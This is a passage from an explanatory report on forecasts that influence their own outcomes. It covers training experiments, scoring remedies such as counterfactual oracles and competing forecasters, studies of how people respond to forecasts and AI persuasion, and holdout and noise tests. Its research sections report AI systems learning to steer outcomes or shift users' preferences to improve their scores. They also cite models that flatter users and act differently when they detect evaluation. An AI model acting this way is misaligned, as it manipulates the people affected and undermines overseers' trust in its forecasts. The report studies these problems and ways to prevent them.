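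Another simulation covered forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated linear responses. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The forecaster's influence had a correlation of only 0.31 with the size of the error, so modest influence alone isn't enough to predict how wrong a particular forecast will be.

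### Whether trained systems learn to use their influence

A forecaster who knows R and chooses the best-scoring report is an idealisation. Developers usually adjust a model to fit outcomes that have already occurred, so no adjustment can improve the fit by changing the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind can settle on a correct public forecast, as it does on the clean-up day. If there are several correct forecasts, their scores don't affect which one the retraining reaches.

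*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four other ways the incentive can still affect a system. A system might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep only the systems with the best scores. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect events. And developers might use a training method that doesn't rely on gradual adjustment.

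Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the effect of selecting among systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A system "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training almost never led the program to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations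 of copies, the programs often learned to make a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

A second test used a game in which a program loses half a point immediately by cooperating and gains a full point in the next round. The training method was supposed to count only the current round, so the program should have learned not to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced programs that cooperated. A standard learning method with no selection among copies did too, with cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program's current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated earlier. Developers therefore can't be sure that a system will ignore its future influence just because they set the training method to ignore future rewards.

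Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which kind of article each user will click. Seeing an article increases a simulated user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the result does not measure how easily real readers change, but it does show that the choice of training method can increase steering even when the measure of success stays the same.

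They tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any change a program caused would benefit a different one. This largely worked in the two simple tests, but not in the news recommender.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders rewarded for engagement, meaning how much users value what they choose. They compared a system trained for immediate engagement with one trained for longer-term engagement. In their simulation, people with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more reward by moving users towards those preferences.

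The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users. The last two columns show the value of the same chosen items, first by users' initial preferences and then by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
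| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would not have valued before. The immediate system moved people in the same direction, though less. Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term system for leading users away from the two comparison sets of preferences. The penalised system lost about 30 per cent of its engagement but scored much better in the other columns. The penalty worked nearly as well when they trained the system on a model of users learned from past clicks, which matters because a real company can't observe preferences directly.

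They acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation. They also had to assume a rule linking people's preferences to their choices. Natural change in preferences is hard to define, and random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. Penalizing a system for shifting people away from their original preferences would also discourage it from introducing them to music they would come to love.

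None of these experiments shows an intention, which would require the system to choose a forecast because of the effect it expects the forecast to have. In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, the program consisted of two adjustable numbers and received no information about its surroundings, so it could not have represented a plan. Selection alone produced the behaviour. The mathematics establishes an incentive, and the simulations show that some training methods turn it into a learned tendency. That tendency may harm people affected by the forecasts as much as an intention would.

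Large language models can reason about how readers will react, which makes deliberate steering harder to dismiss. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that these models flatter users and adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. They attribute part of the problem to training that rewards answers for their effect on human evaluators. But evidence that models flatter users doesn't establish that they would change an outcome so that a forecast scores well.

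### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a system only when its forecast could not have affected the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a version called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the users never see its answer, and an automatic process records the answer, waits for the outcome and calculates the reward. The rest of the time, the users read the answer and the system gets no reward, whatever the outcome.

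A forecast that nobody reads can't improve its score by influencing readers. The system's best strategy is therefore to report what would happen if nobody read the answer. It must do this every time because it can't tell in advance which answers the users will see. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the system's reward.

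Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read a forecast, the company earned a fixed amount. When investors and customers read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. By the same formula, only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

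The oracle thus answers only the private question, which can be the one a user needs answered. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that prove false because someone acts on them. A health department deciding whether to vaccinate needs to know how many people would fall ill without the warning. But a driver wants to know how busy the road will be after everyone has seen the forecast, and this oracle was not trained to predict that.

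The design also fails if the system can influence the outcome through another channel. Suppose ten navigation companies use copies of the same traffic model and one of them hides its forecast for a morning. Most drivers still see the forecast in the other nine apps. The company scores the hidden forecast against traffic that the model has affected, so the model again has an incentive to steer traffic. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a similar mistake, in which users who don't receive an answer put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

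Withholding answers also has practical drawbacks. If users withhold one answer in a hundred, the system learns from only one question in a hundred. Some questions have no answer unless people act. To train an oracle on whether a new treatment works, doctors must give the treatment even when they haven't seen the forecast. Holdout groups apply the same principle by withholding forecasts from some people rather than on some occasions. The 2021 design withholds no answers because the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, but its forecasts are then only as good as that model's predictions of what would happen if nobody read them.

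Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This stops it from sending a long manipulative message, but a one-word answer can still start a bank run. They advise against using such an oracle when naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

### Changing what counts as a good score

A client can instead keep publishing the forecasts and remove the reward for making people predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability, which is the first term of the Brier formula under influence. On the clean-up day, a forecast of 60 per cent would then score 0 and a forecast of 100 per cent would score 0.04, so the honest forecast would get the better score.

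The client doesn't know the resulting probability and must estimate it from several outcomes under the same forecast. If 80 of 100 residents came after a forecast of 100 per cent, the squared gap would be 0.04, minus a correction of about 0.0016 for chance. This estimate is easy to make for a town's residents but impossible for a single election. It also doesn't determine which forecast to publish when several would be correct, as in the strike example.

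Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each decision the client might take. If the decision is the only way the forecast can affect the outcome, each of these conditional forecasts has a single correct answer. But the forecaster can gain by influencing the decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from 2010. In medical terms, one treatment succeeds in 50 per cent of cases and another in 25 per cent, and the patient will choose whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If she claims that the better treatment succeeds in only 20 per cent of cases, the patient chooses the worse one and her expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the patient never tries the better treatment.

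Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete and score each against the average of the others. Suppose a second forecaster reports both treatments honestly, and the patient believes the more favourable forecast for each and so chooses the better treatment. The honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 on average and the liar's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. If the liar had somehow steered the patient to the worse treatment, both would have scored 0.19. The liar would have gained no advantage, because making the outcome more predictable helps every competitor equally.

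Hudson proves that under this arrangement the client always gets the preferred option and an honest forecast for it. Forecasts about the rejected options may be inaccurate unless the client sometimes chooses at random. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition provides the guarantee, so developers can't expect the incentive for honesty to arise by accident.

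The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training them through their effect on the client's choice. Without competition, the networks forecast the chosen action well but became less accurate about the others, and the client's results stopped improving. Both accuracy and results kept improving when the networks competed, and competition also removed manipulative behaviour that networks had already learned. The test used two versions of a single network as rivals, which takes little compute, but such rivals are likely to make the same errors. Competition doesn't correct those shared errors, even though it removes the rivals' reason to steer the client's choice.

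### Training a system to have no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to keep the incentive out of training entirely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would build theories to explain data and estimate the probability of answers to questions. Their 2026 paper describes its central part, the Predictor, in more detail.

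The Predictor's training is meant to be consequence-invariant. Developers train it to explain a fixed set of data, and they never use the results of publishing its forecasts as a reward or as a reason to prefer one version over another. The Predictor may forecast how its own answer would change the world, but, as *AI Safety* (2026) explains, causing that change doesn't improve its training score. A separate process would also record a sentence from a news article as a claim that a certain person made at a certain time, rather than as a fact. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor will then explain people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

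They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold. The main assumption is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are extremely rare among those that training might produce. Since training never rewards the pattern, it would have to arise by chance. The argument is more plausible for an elaborate deception than for the bank run, where one exaggerated number is enough. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. They specify what the process for labelling the data must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it, so an important part of the design exists only on paper.

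Even if a Predictor had no stake in the outcome, its published forecasts would still influence what people do, such as how many workers join a strike. Bengio and colleagues leave a separate layer of software to decide whether to release an answer, using the Predictor to estimate the harm of releasing it.

The hardest condition to maintain may be that the market doesn't reward systems for influencing what they forecast. If clients compare several systems and renew their contracts with those that have the best Brier scores, they select for influence as well as knowledge, even if every developer trained its system without rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts. Population-based training similarly selected for influence in programs that had shown no tendency toward it under ordinary training.

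## Laboratory and survey experiments on how people respond to forecasts and AI judgements

A forecaster gains from influence only if people respond to forecasts, and the town, strike and bank examples used invented response functions. Experimenters can measure real responses because they control what each participant sees. They can make up a number, show it to people chosen at random, and compare them with people who saw a different number or none. The made-up number is not based on any information about the people who see it, so if their behaviour moves towards it, seeing the number caused the match.

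### False rankings that became true

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested Merton's idea with 12,207 participants in an online music market. Participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, download the ones they liked, and see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Once the market had produced a ranking, Salganik and Watts inverted it by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

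For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not come true. *Leading the Herd Astray* also reports that the false counts led participants to download fewer songs overall and made a song's popularity depend less on its appeal.

A later article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, describes how a better option can recover. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. This second group makes the better option a little more popular, which leads others to choose it too, until it takes the lead. Recovery requires enough people who can tell that the option is better, which may be why only the best songs recovered from a false ranking.

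Anyone who judged the false ranking by later downloads would have counted many of its mistakes as correct. The mistakes would have been easiest to see among the best songs. But the setting made participants easier to influence, because they had no earlier opinion of the bands and a bad choice wasted only a few minutes.

The music market displayed past popularity, but *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017) used forecasts, in a game about risk. Forty participants each inflated 180 virtual balloons for real money, deciding each time when to stop. Simple messages that the odds might soon improve or worsen changed how much risk participants took and how much they earned. The effect lasted, even though the odds never systematically changed. With only 40 people in one kind of game, the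 experiment is better evidence that such an effect exists than of its usual size.

### Markets in which forecasts set the price

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict the next price, and the average of their predictions determines it. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues ran one in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 people in 13 markets of six (*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, 2004). Participants earned more for more accurate forecasts. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not other participants' forecasts.

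Some markets had positive feedback, in which higher forecasts raise the price. Shares can behave like this, because traders who expect a high price buy and so push the price up. Over 50 rounds, the experimenters calculated each price as

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3).

The other markets had negative feedback, in which higher forecasts lower the price. Farmers who expect a high price for a crop plant more of it, for example, and the large harvest makes it cheap. The formula was

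price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast).

Both formulas also included a small random amount. They are response functions with slopes of 20/21 and −20/21, and each has a single fixed point at 60. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and one that was off by seven or more earned nothing (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*). The table applies these rules, without the random amount, to a round in which all six participants make the same forecast.

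| Everyone's forecast | Price with positive feedback | Points each | Price with negative feedback | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60.0 | 1,300 | 60.0 | 1,300 |
| 65 | 64.8 | 1,298 | 55.2 | 0 |
| 70 | 69.5 | 1,294 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 79.0 | 1,276 | 41.0 | 0 |

A shared mistake is expensive at once under negative feedback but costs little under positive feedback. If six people in the positive market all forecast 80, they lose less than 2 per cent of their possible earnings, although their forecast is 20 above the self-sustaining price of 60. Their forecast error is one twenty-first of their distance from 60. In the negative market, the same forecasts produce an error of almost twice that distance, about 41 times as large as in the positive market. An observer who looked only at forecast errors would think that the participants in the positive market understood it almost perfectly.

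People behaved as these incentives suggest. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports that prices in the negative markets converged to their equilibrium value, usually within about ten rounds. In the positive markets, prices often swung widely around 60, and some were still swinging at the end. Participants in the positive markets followed trends, whereas those in the negative markets ignored them. When the price in a positive market had just risen by one euro, that rise alone led participants to raise their next forecast by 67 cents on average.

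Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2024, replacing the six people with copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The instructions were close to the human ones, and the copies always saw the full price history. When they were also shown their own reasoning from the last three rounds, they reproduced the main contrast between negative and positive feedback. With negative feedback, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings like those of some human groups. But GPT-4 failed to converge in either market when it was shown only one round of its reasoning. Both models also varied less in their forecasting strategies than people did.

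The models wrote down their reasons before each forecast. In one of the GPT-3.5 bubbles, the price stopped rising when one copy of the model lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros, even though it had written that it expected the price to rise further. An analyst who relied on the written reasons would therefore have missed the turning point. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to the random variation they had set the model to use.

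Newer models differ from one another more sharply. In the asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash made forecasts at or very near the fundamental price, the price justified by an asset's expected returns. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced large speculative bubbles. Its behaviour was closer to people's than perfectly rational trading would be, although human bubbles took longer to form and burst far sooner. In markets where bubbles formed, few model copies mentioned the fundamental price and many extended recent trends aggressively.

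A bank choosing between two such models would learn little from their forecast errors in a market made up of copies of the same model, because positive feedback would make both look accurate most of the time. The bank would need to compare their forecasts with the fundamental price. The experimenters know this price because they wrote the formula for it, but nobody has such a formula for the price of a house.

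### Election forecasts and turnout

Before the 2016 American presidential election, news organisations published forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, asked whether such forecasts keep people from voting. A small lead in votes can mean a large probability of victory. In their first experiment, for example, a candidate expected to receive 55 per cent of the vote had an 87 per cent chance of winning.

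The 4,151 participants, from a Pew Research Center survey panel, read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. They saw that candidate's projected vote share, probability of winning, or both. On average, people who read "55 per cent of the vote" expected the candidate to receive 56.5 per cent, while those who read "87 per cent chance of winning" expected 64.6 per cent of the vote. Across all the projections, the probability format made people about seven points more certain of the winner, on a scale from 0 to 100.

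The format of the forecast barely affected whether people planned to vote, and about 93 per cent said they would whichever format they saw. After adjusting for party and past voting, Westwood and colleagues found that extreme probabilities made people slightly less willing to vote, but they describe this result as exploratory. They also note that telling a survey you will vote takes much less effort than voting.

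Their second experiment therefore made voting cost money. The 1,171 participants played a game of five rounds, in which each player belonged to one of two teams and started with 15 dollars. Voting for the team cost a dollar, and every player then gained two dollars if their team won or lost two if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a probability of victory that supposedly came from a poll of the players. The experimenters had drawn both numbers at random.

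Players voted less often as the probability moved away from 50 per cent in either direction. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even. The displayed vote share had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with 238 players, the probability's effect was about the same whether players thought that 32 or 512 people were taking part, so they probably weren't calculating the chance that their own vote would decide the result.

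The effect on a real election depends on who sees the forecast. In an invented district, 10,200 people favour candidate A and 9,800 favour candidate B, and 60 per cent of each group would vote without a forecast. A would win by 6,120 votes to 5,880. Suppose a published forecast gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning, and people respond as they did in the game. If everyone reads it, turnout falls to 56.6 per cent on both sides, and A still wins, by 5,773 to 5,547. If only A's supporters read it, only their turnout falls, and A loses by 5,773 to 5,880.

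Westwood and colleagues suspect that something similar may have hurt Clinton, because forecasting websites had a mostly left-leaning audience. The game can't establish this, because its players had no candidates to care about and no civic duty to vote, and voting maximised their expected earnings only if they had more than a 25 per cent chance of deciding the result.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. *Projecting Confidence* cites a field experiment in which calls telling people about polls that showed a close race raised turnout among those reached. Postcards with similar messages had no effect in two other experiments, although the researchers couldn't check whether anyone had read them. In French overseas territories, turnout was 12 percentage points lower when mainland exit polls came out before residents had voted. But an exit poll describes votes that others have already cast,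 so it leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does. None of these studies tested a published probability of winning, and the effect of publishing one on actual turnout remains unknown.

A mistake on election night in 2018 suggests that such forecasts can influence other forecasters. At about 8.15 pm, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model had misread partial vote counts. The odds of a Republican victory on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and US government bond yields briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The Republicans lost the House. Traders may have misread the same partial counts independently, but if they were following FiveThirtyEight, the agreement between its forecast and the betting odds was not evidence that either was right.

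### People who adopt an AI system's bias

An AI system can influence how people judge what is in front of them. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether groups of faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly too often. An AI system trained on their answers chose it even more often, and new participants who saw the system's judgements became more inclined to choose "sad".

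People's bias grew significantly more when they interacted with the AI system than when they interacted only with other people. Glickman and Sharot give two reasons for this. The AI system exaggerated the bias in its training data, and people treated its judgements differently from a person's. The Debrief, a science news site, reports that the AI's judgements were less likely to influence participants when the researchers told them the judgements came from another person.

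The AI system would have looked more accurate to anyone who judged it against people's later answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 groups of faces are more sad than happy, and that the system calls these 50 and another 15 sad. At first, people classify every group correctly, so they disagree with the system about 15 groups. After seeing its judgements, they also call ten of the extra 15 sad. They now disagree with the system about only five groups, but the system is no more accurate than before, and people have gone from no errors to ten. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change follows from the experiment.

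The researchers could detect the shared error because they had assembled the pictures and knew the right answer. Many AI systems judge things for which human opinion is the only standard, such as whether a comment is offensive. If people increasingly agree with such a system, it is hard to tell whether they are adopting its errors or judging better with its help, since accurate AI judgements also influenced people in these experiments and improved their answers.

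### How long AI persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were trying to persuade people, whereas nobody had designed the judgements in the face experiments to persuade. Its four experiments covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

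Compared with the control conversation, the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, raised agreement by about 12.9 points. Experienced competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

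In a separate test with real money, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which partners had made false claims. People are therefore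 unlikely to discount a system that often gets its facts wrong.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the AI systems' remaining advantage in changing opinions held up when they checked for bias from people not answering.

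These figures matter for checking an AI system's forecasts of public opinion. Suppose average agreement with a proposal is 50, a system wrongly forecasts 62, and everyone then has one conversation with it of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues studied. A survey immediately afterwards would find agreement of about 63, so the forecast would seem wrong by only one point. A survey ten months later would find about 52, so the forecast would seem wrong by ten points, close to its original error of 12.

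The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and the systems made no forecasts. A chatbot that gives an estimate on request may influence opinion much less. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading. If repeated conversations did sustain it, waiting ten months to survey people would reveal little, because the influence would continue up to the day of the survey.

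### When many responses combine

Most of the other experiments covered even shorter periods. The players in the election game saw five random forecasts, too few to learn that the forecasts were worthless, and showed no sign of paying less attention to them by the last round. People who use a navigation service every day have hundreds of chances to notice its mistakes, and may come to trust it less or follow it out of habit.

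Effects measured in participants are also hard to scale up to a population. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people encounter digital content varies far more than how persuasive that content is, and that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. A less persuasive message that reaches everyone could therefore have a larger total effect. Election campaigns may also respond to a forecast by moving money and volunteers to close races, which could raise turnout in some places and lower it in others.

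Other people's reactions can enlarge or reduce an effect even when each person follows the same rule. In the Amsterdam markets, suppose all six participants expect the last price to continue and a rumour adds one euro to the price in every round. With positive feedback, each increase raises the next forecasts, and the price eventually settles 21 euros higher, at 81. With negative feedback, the higher forecasts push the price back down, and it settles about half a euro higher. An experimenter who showed each participant a price separately and asked for the next one would get the same answers in both markets.

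## Randomised tests on systems in use

The operator of a working system can randomly choose which people its predictions reach. Random selection makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the predictions influenced people. The operator can also test the system's accuracy more fairly on the people whom the predictions never reached.

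Holdout groups and added noise require the help of the company or institution that runs the system. An institution can also assign predictions at random before it has a model. Outside researchers can run some tests without the operator's help if users agree to install a browser extension.

### Holdout groups

The university that forecast a 40 per cent drop-out rate couldn't see how many students would have left if nobody had used the forecast, but a holdout group can provide an estimate. Suppose the university picks 1,000 of its 10,000 new students at random, makes predictions for them as usual, and shows those predictions to nobody until the year is over. If 30 per cent of the holdout group and 40 per cent of the other students leave, the university is in case B, where the forecast was too high and its use drove students out. If 40 per cent of both groups leave, it is in case A. Chance could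 easily shift the holdout figure by three points in either direction, but rarely by enough to confuse the two cases.

Using a prediction usually involves several steps, and the university can withhold each one separately. Making the prediction may require asking students in a questionnaire whether they have thought about leaving, which could put the idea into their heads. Telling students their score may discourage them, while the tutoring that follows may help. The table shows invented results for four random groups of 2,500 students.

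| Group | Questionnaire and prediction | Student told the score | Tutoring offered | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | No | No | No | 38% |
| Holdout | Yes | No | No | 40% |
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | 45% |
| Disclosure and tutoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |

The forecast of 40 per cent was right about the holdout group. The two-point difference between the first two rows could be the effect of the questionnaire, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size between groups of 2,500. Disclosure raised departures by five points, and tutoring lowered them by 15 among students who knew their score. A university that compared only the last row with the holdout group would see a ten-point improvement and might never learn that disclosure did harm. Offering tutoring without disclosing the score might work better, but the university would need a fifth group to test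 this, because students may respond differently when they don't know why they are being offered help.

A holdout group can also reveal influence that does not show up in the totals. By comparing the holdout group with other students separately at low and high risk, the university could find out whether advisers caused some students to leave and kept an equal number of others from leaving.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a similar test that The Washington Post ran before it launched AI answers in its website's search feature. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above the usual search results, while 26,639 saw only the usual results. Both groups searched the same articles. A newspaper could use the same method to test a system that predicts readers' interests, although the AI answers in this test weren't forecasts.

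The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the period included a presidential election. If more readers got AI answers in election week, a simple comparison would mix the effect of the answers with the effect of the news. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, by more than chance would explain. The researchers adjusted for these differences and for the week of each reader's first search, and their estimates barely changed. They still had to rely on the publisher's statement that readers' characteristics played no part in the assignment.

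Withholding a useful prediction can do harm. In the invented university results, about 250 more students left the holdout group than would have left with disclosure and tutoring. The university's defence is that it didn't know this in advance. It could just as easily have adopted disclosure alone, which would have driven out 125 more students from a group of that size.

A smaller holdout group does less harm but gives a less precise estimate. Reducing the group from 2,500 students to 500 lowers the number of extra departures from about 250 to about 50, but raises the margin of error on the group's drop-out rate from about two percentage points to about four. If there are too few tutors for everyone at risk, a lottery for places creates a holdout group without reducing the number of students who get help, but the results apply only to the kind of students who entered the lottery.

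A hospital testing a sepsis alert has a harder choice, because a patient may die without the warning. It could introduce the alert ward by ward in a random order, so that every ward gets it eventually. Once the evidence shows that the alert saves lives, keeping a holdout group is difficult to justify, even though the hospital will find it harder to check the alert's accuracy without one. The counterfactual oracle also requires withholding answers that could be useful, since it learns only from answers that nobody reads.

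### Adding noise to live predictions

Switching predictions off for some people isn't always practical. Large companies often feed one model's output into many other programs, and engineers may not know how those programs should behave without it, or every route by which the model's predictions return to it as data. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed leaving the system on and adding a small random number to each prediction.

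*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives the example of a model that scores how likely a search query is to have commercial intent. One of its inputs is the price advertisers pay for a click. If another team starts using the score to fetch more ads for queries that look commercial, more advertisers compete for those queries and the price of a click rises. The higher price then raises the model's next score, even if its first score was a mistake.

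The method has four steps:

1. Calculate today's prediction for each query as usual.
2. Draw a random number for each query, with an average of zero, and add it to the prediction. Other programs receive only the sum.
3. Calculate the next prediction for each query when new data arrive.
4. Fit a straight line relating the next predictions to the random numbers. The slope of the line is the estimate of feedback.

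In symbols, the estimate is

slope = Cov(next prediction, added noise) / Var(added noise),

where the covariance measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together and the variance measures how widely the noise is spread. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are normally similar anyway, so a correlation between them proves nothing. But the random numbers have no connection with the queries. They can affect the next predictions only if the published predictions changed something in the world that supplies the model's data.

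For example, suppose the engineers add 0.1 to the scores of half the queries and subtract 0.1 from the rest. If the next scores average 0.06 higher in the first half than in the second, a difference of 0.2 in the published score has caused a difference of 0.06 in the next one. The slope is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, so 30 per cent of any change in a published score carries over to the next score.

The next scores also vary for many other reasons, such as holidays and new products. This natural variation hides the effect of the added noise, so the precision of the estimate depends on how large one is compared with the other. With n queries,

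standard error ≈ natural spread / (spread of added noise × √n),

where both spreads are standard deviations. If the natural spread is 0.5, the added noise has a spread of 0.1 and there are 10,000 queries, the standard error is 0.05. A slope of 0.3 would then be easy to detect. If the engineers reduced the added noise to 0.02, the standard error would be 0.25 and they could easily miss the same feedback. They would need 25 times as many queries to restore the original precision.

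Wager and colleagues reduce the natural variation by predicting each next score from today's score and counting only the unexplained remainder. If today's score explains 96 per cent of the variance in the next one, the standard error falls to a fifth of its former size.

Their full method replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, because feedback may begin suddenly when a score crosses a threshold. The method can't determine the curve's height, so they set the average feedback to zero. If publishing any score at all made every query look more commercial by the same amount, the curve would be flat and the engineers would find no feedback, whereas a holdout group would reveal this effect.

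An operator can also relate the added noise to people's outcomes instead of the next predictions. For clean-up days in many similar towns, the slope would be 0.5, which is the sensitivity ε that can't be estimated from ordinary records. But with small amounts of noise, an operator can measure influence only near the forecasts already in use. In the strike example, a forecaster who added a few points of noise to a forecast of 20 per cent would find no influence, although a forecast of 80 per cent would lead most of the workforce to strike.

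Wager and colleagues tried the method in a pilot study on a model that a search engine was using. They took about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the other half according to about six rules. A typical rule raised one of the model's inputs by a random amount if that input was already high and the prediction was positive. They designed the rules to break the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. It also worked in six simpler simulations, including one with no feedback. The pilot supports the statistical method but doesn't show how much feedback the search engine really had.

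More noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, using the estimated feedback to correct each new one. Noise with a spread of 0.7 worked well. With a spread of 0.1 the early corrections were unreliable, and with 1.3 the early predictions were poor and later ones did not make up for them. Those figures apply only to their simulation, but the trade-off is general. The noise is easier to accept in advertising than in criminal sentencing, where a random addition to a risk score could keep someone in prison longer.

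### Assigning predictions at random before deployment

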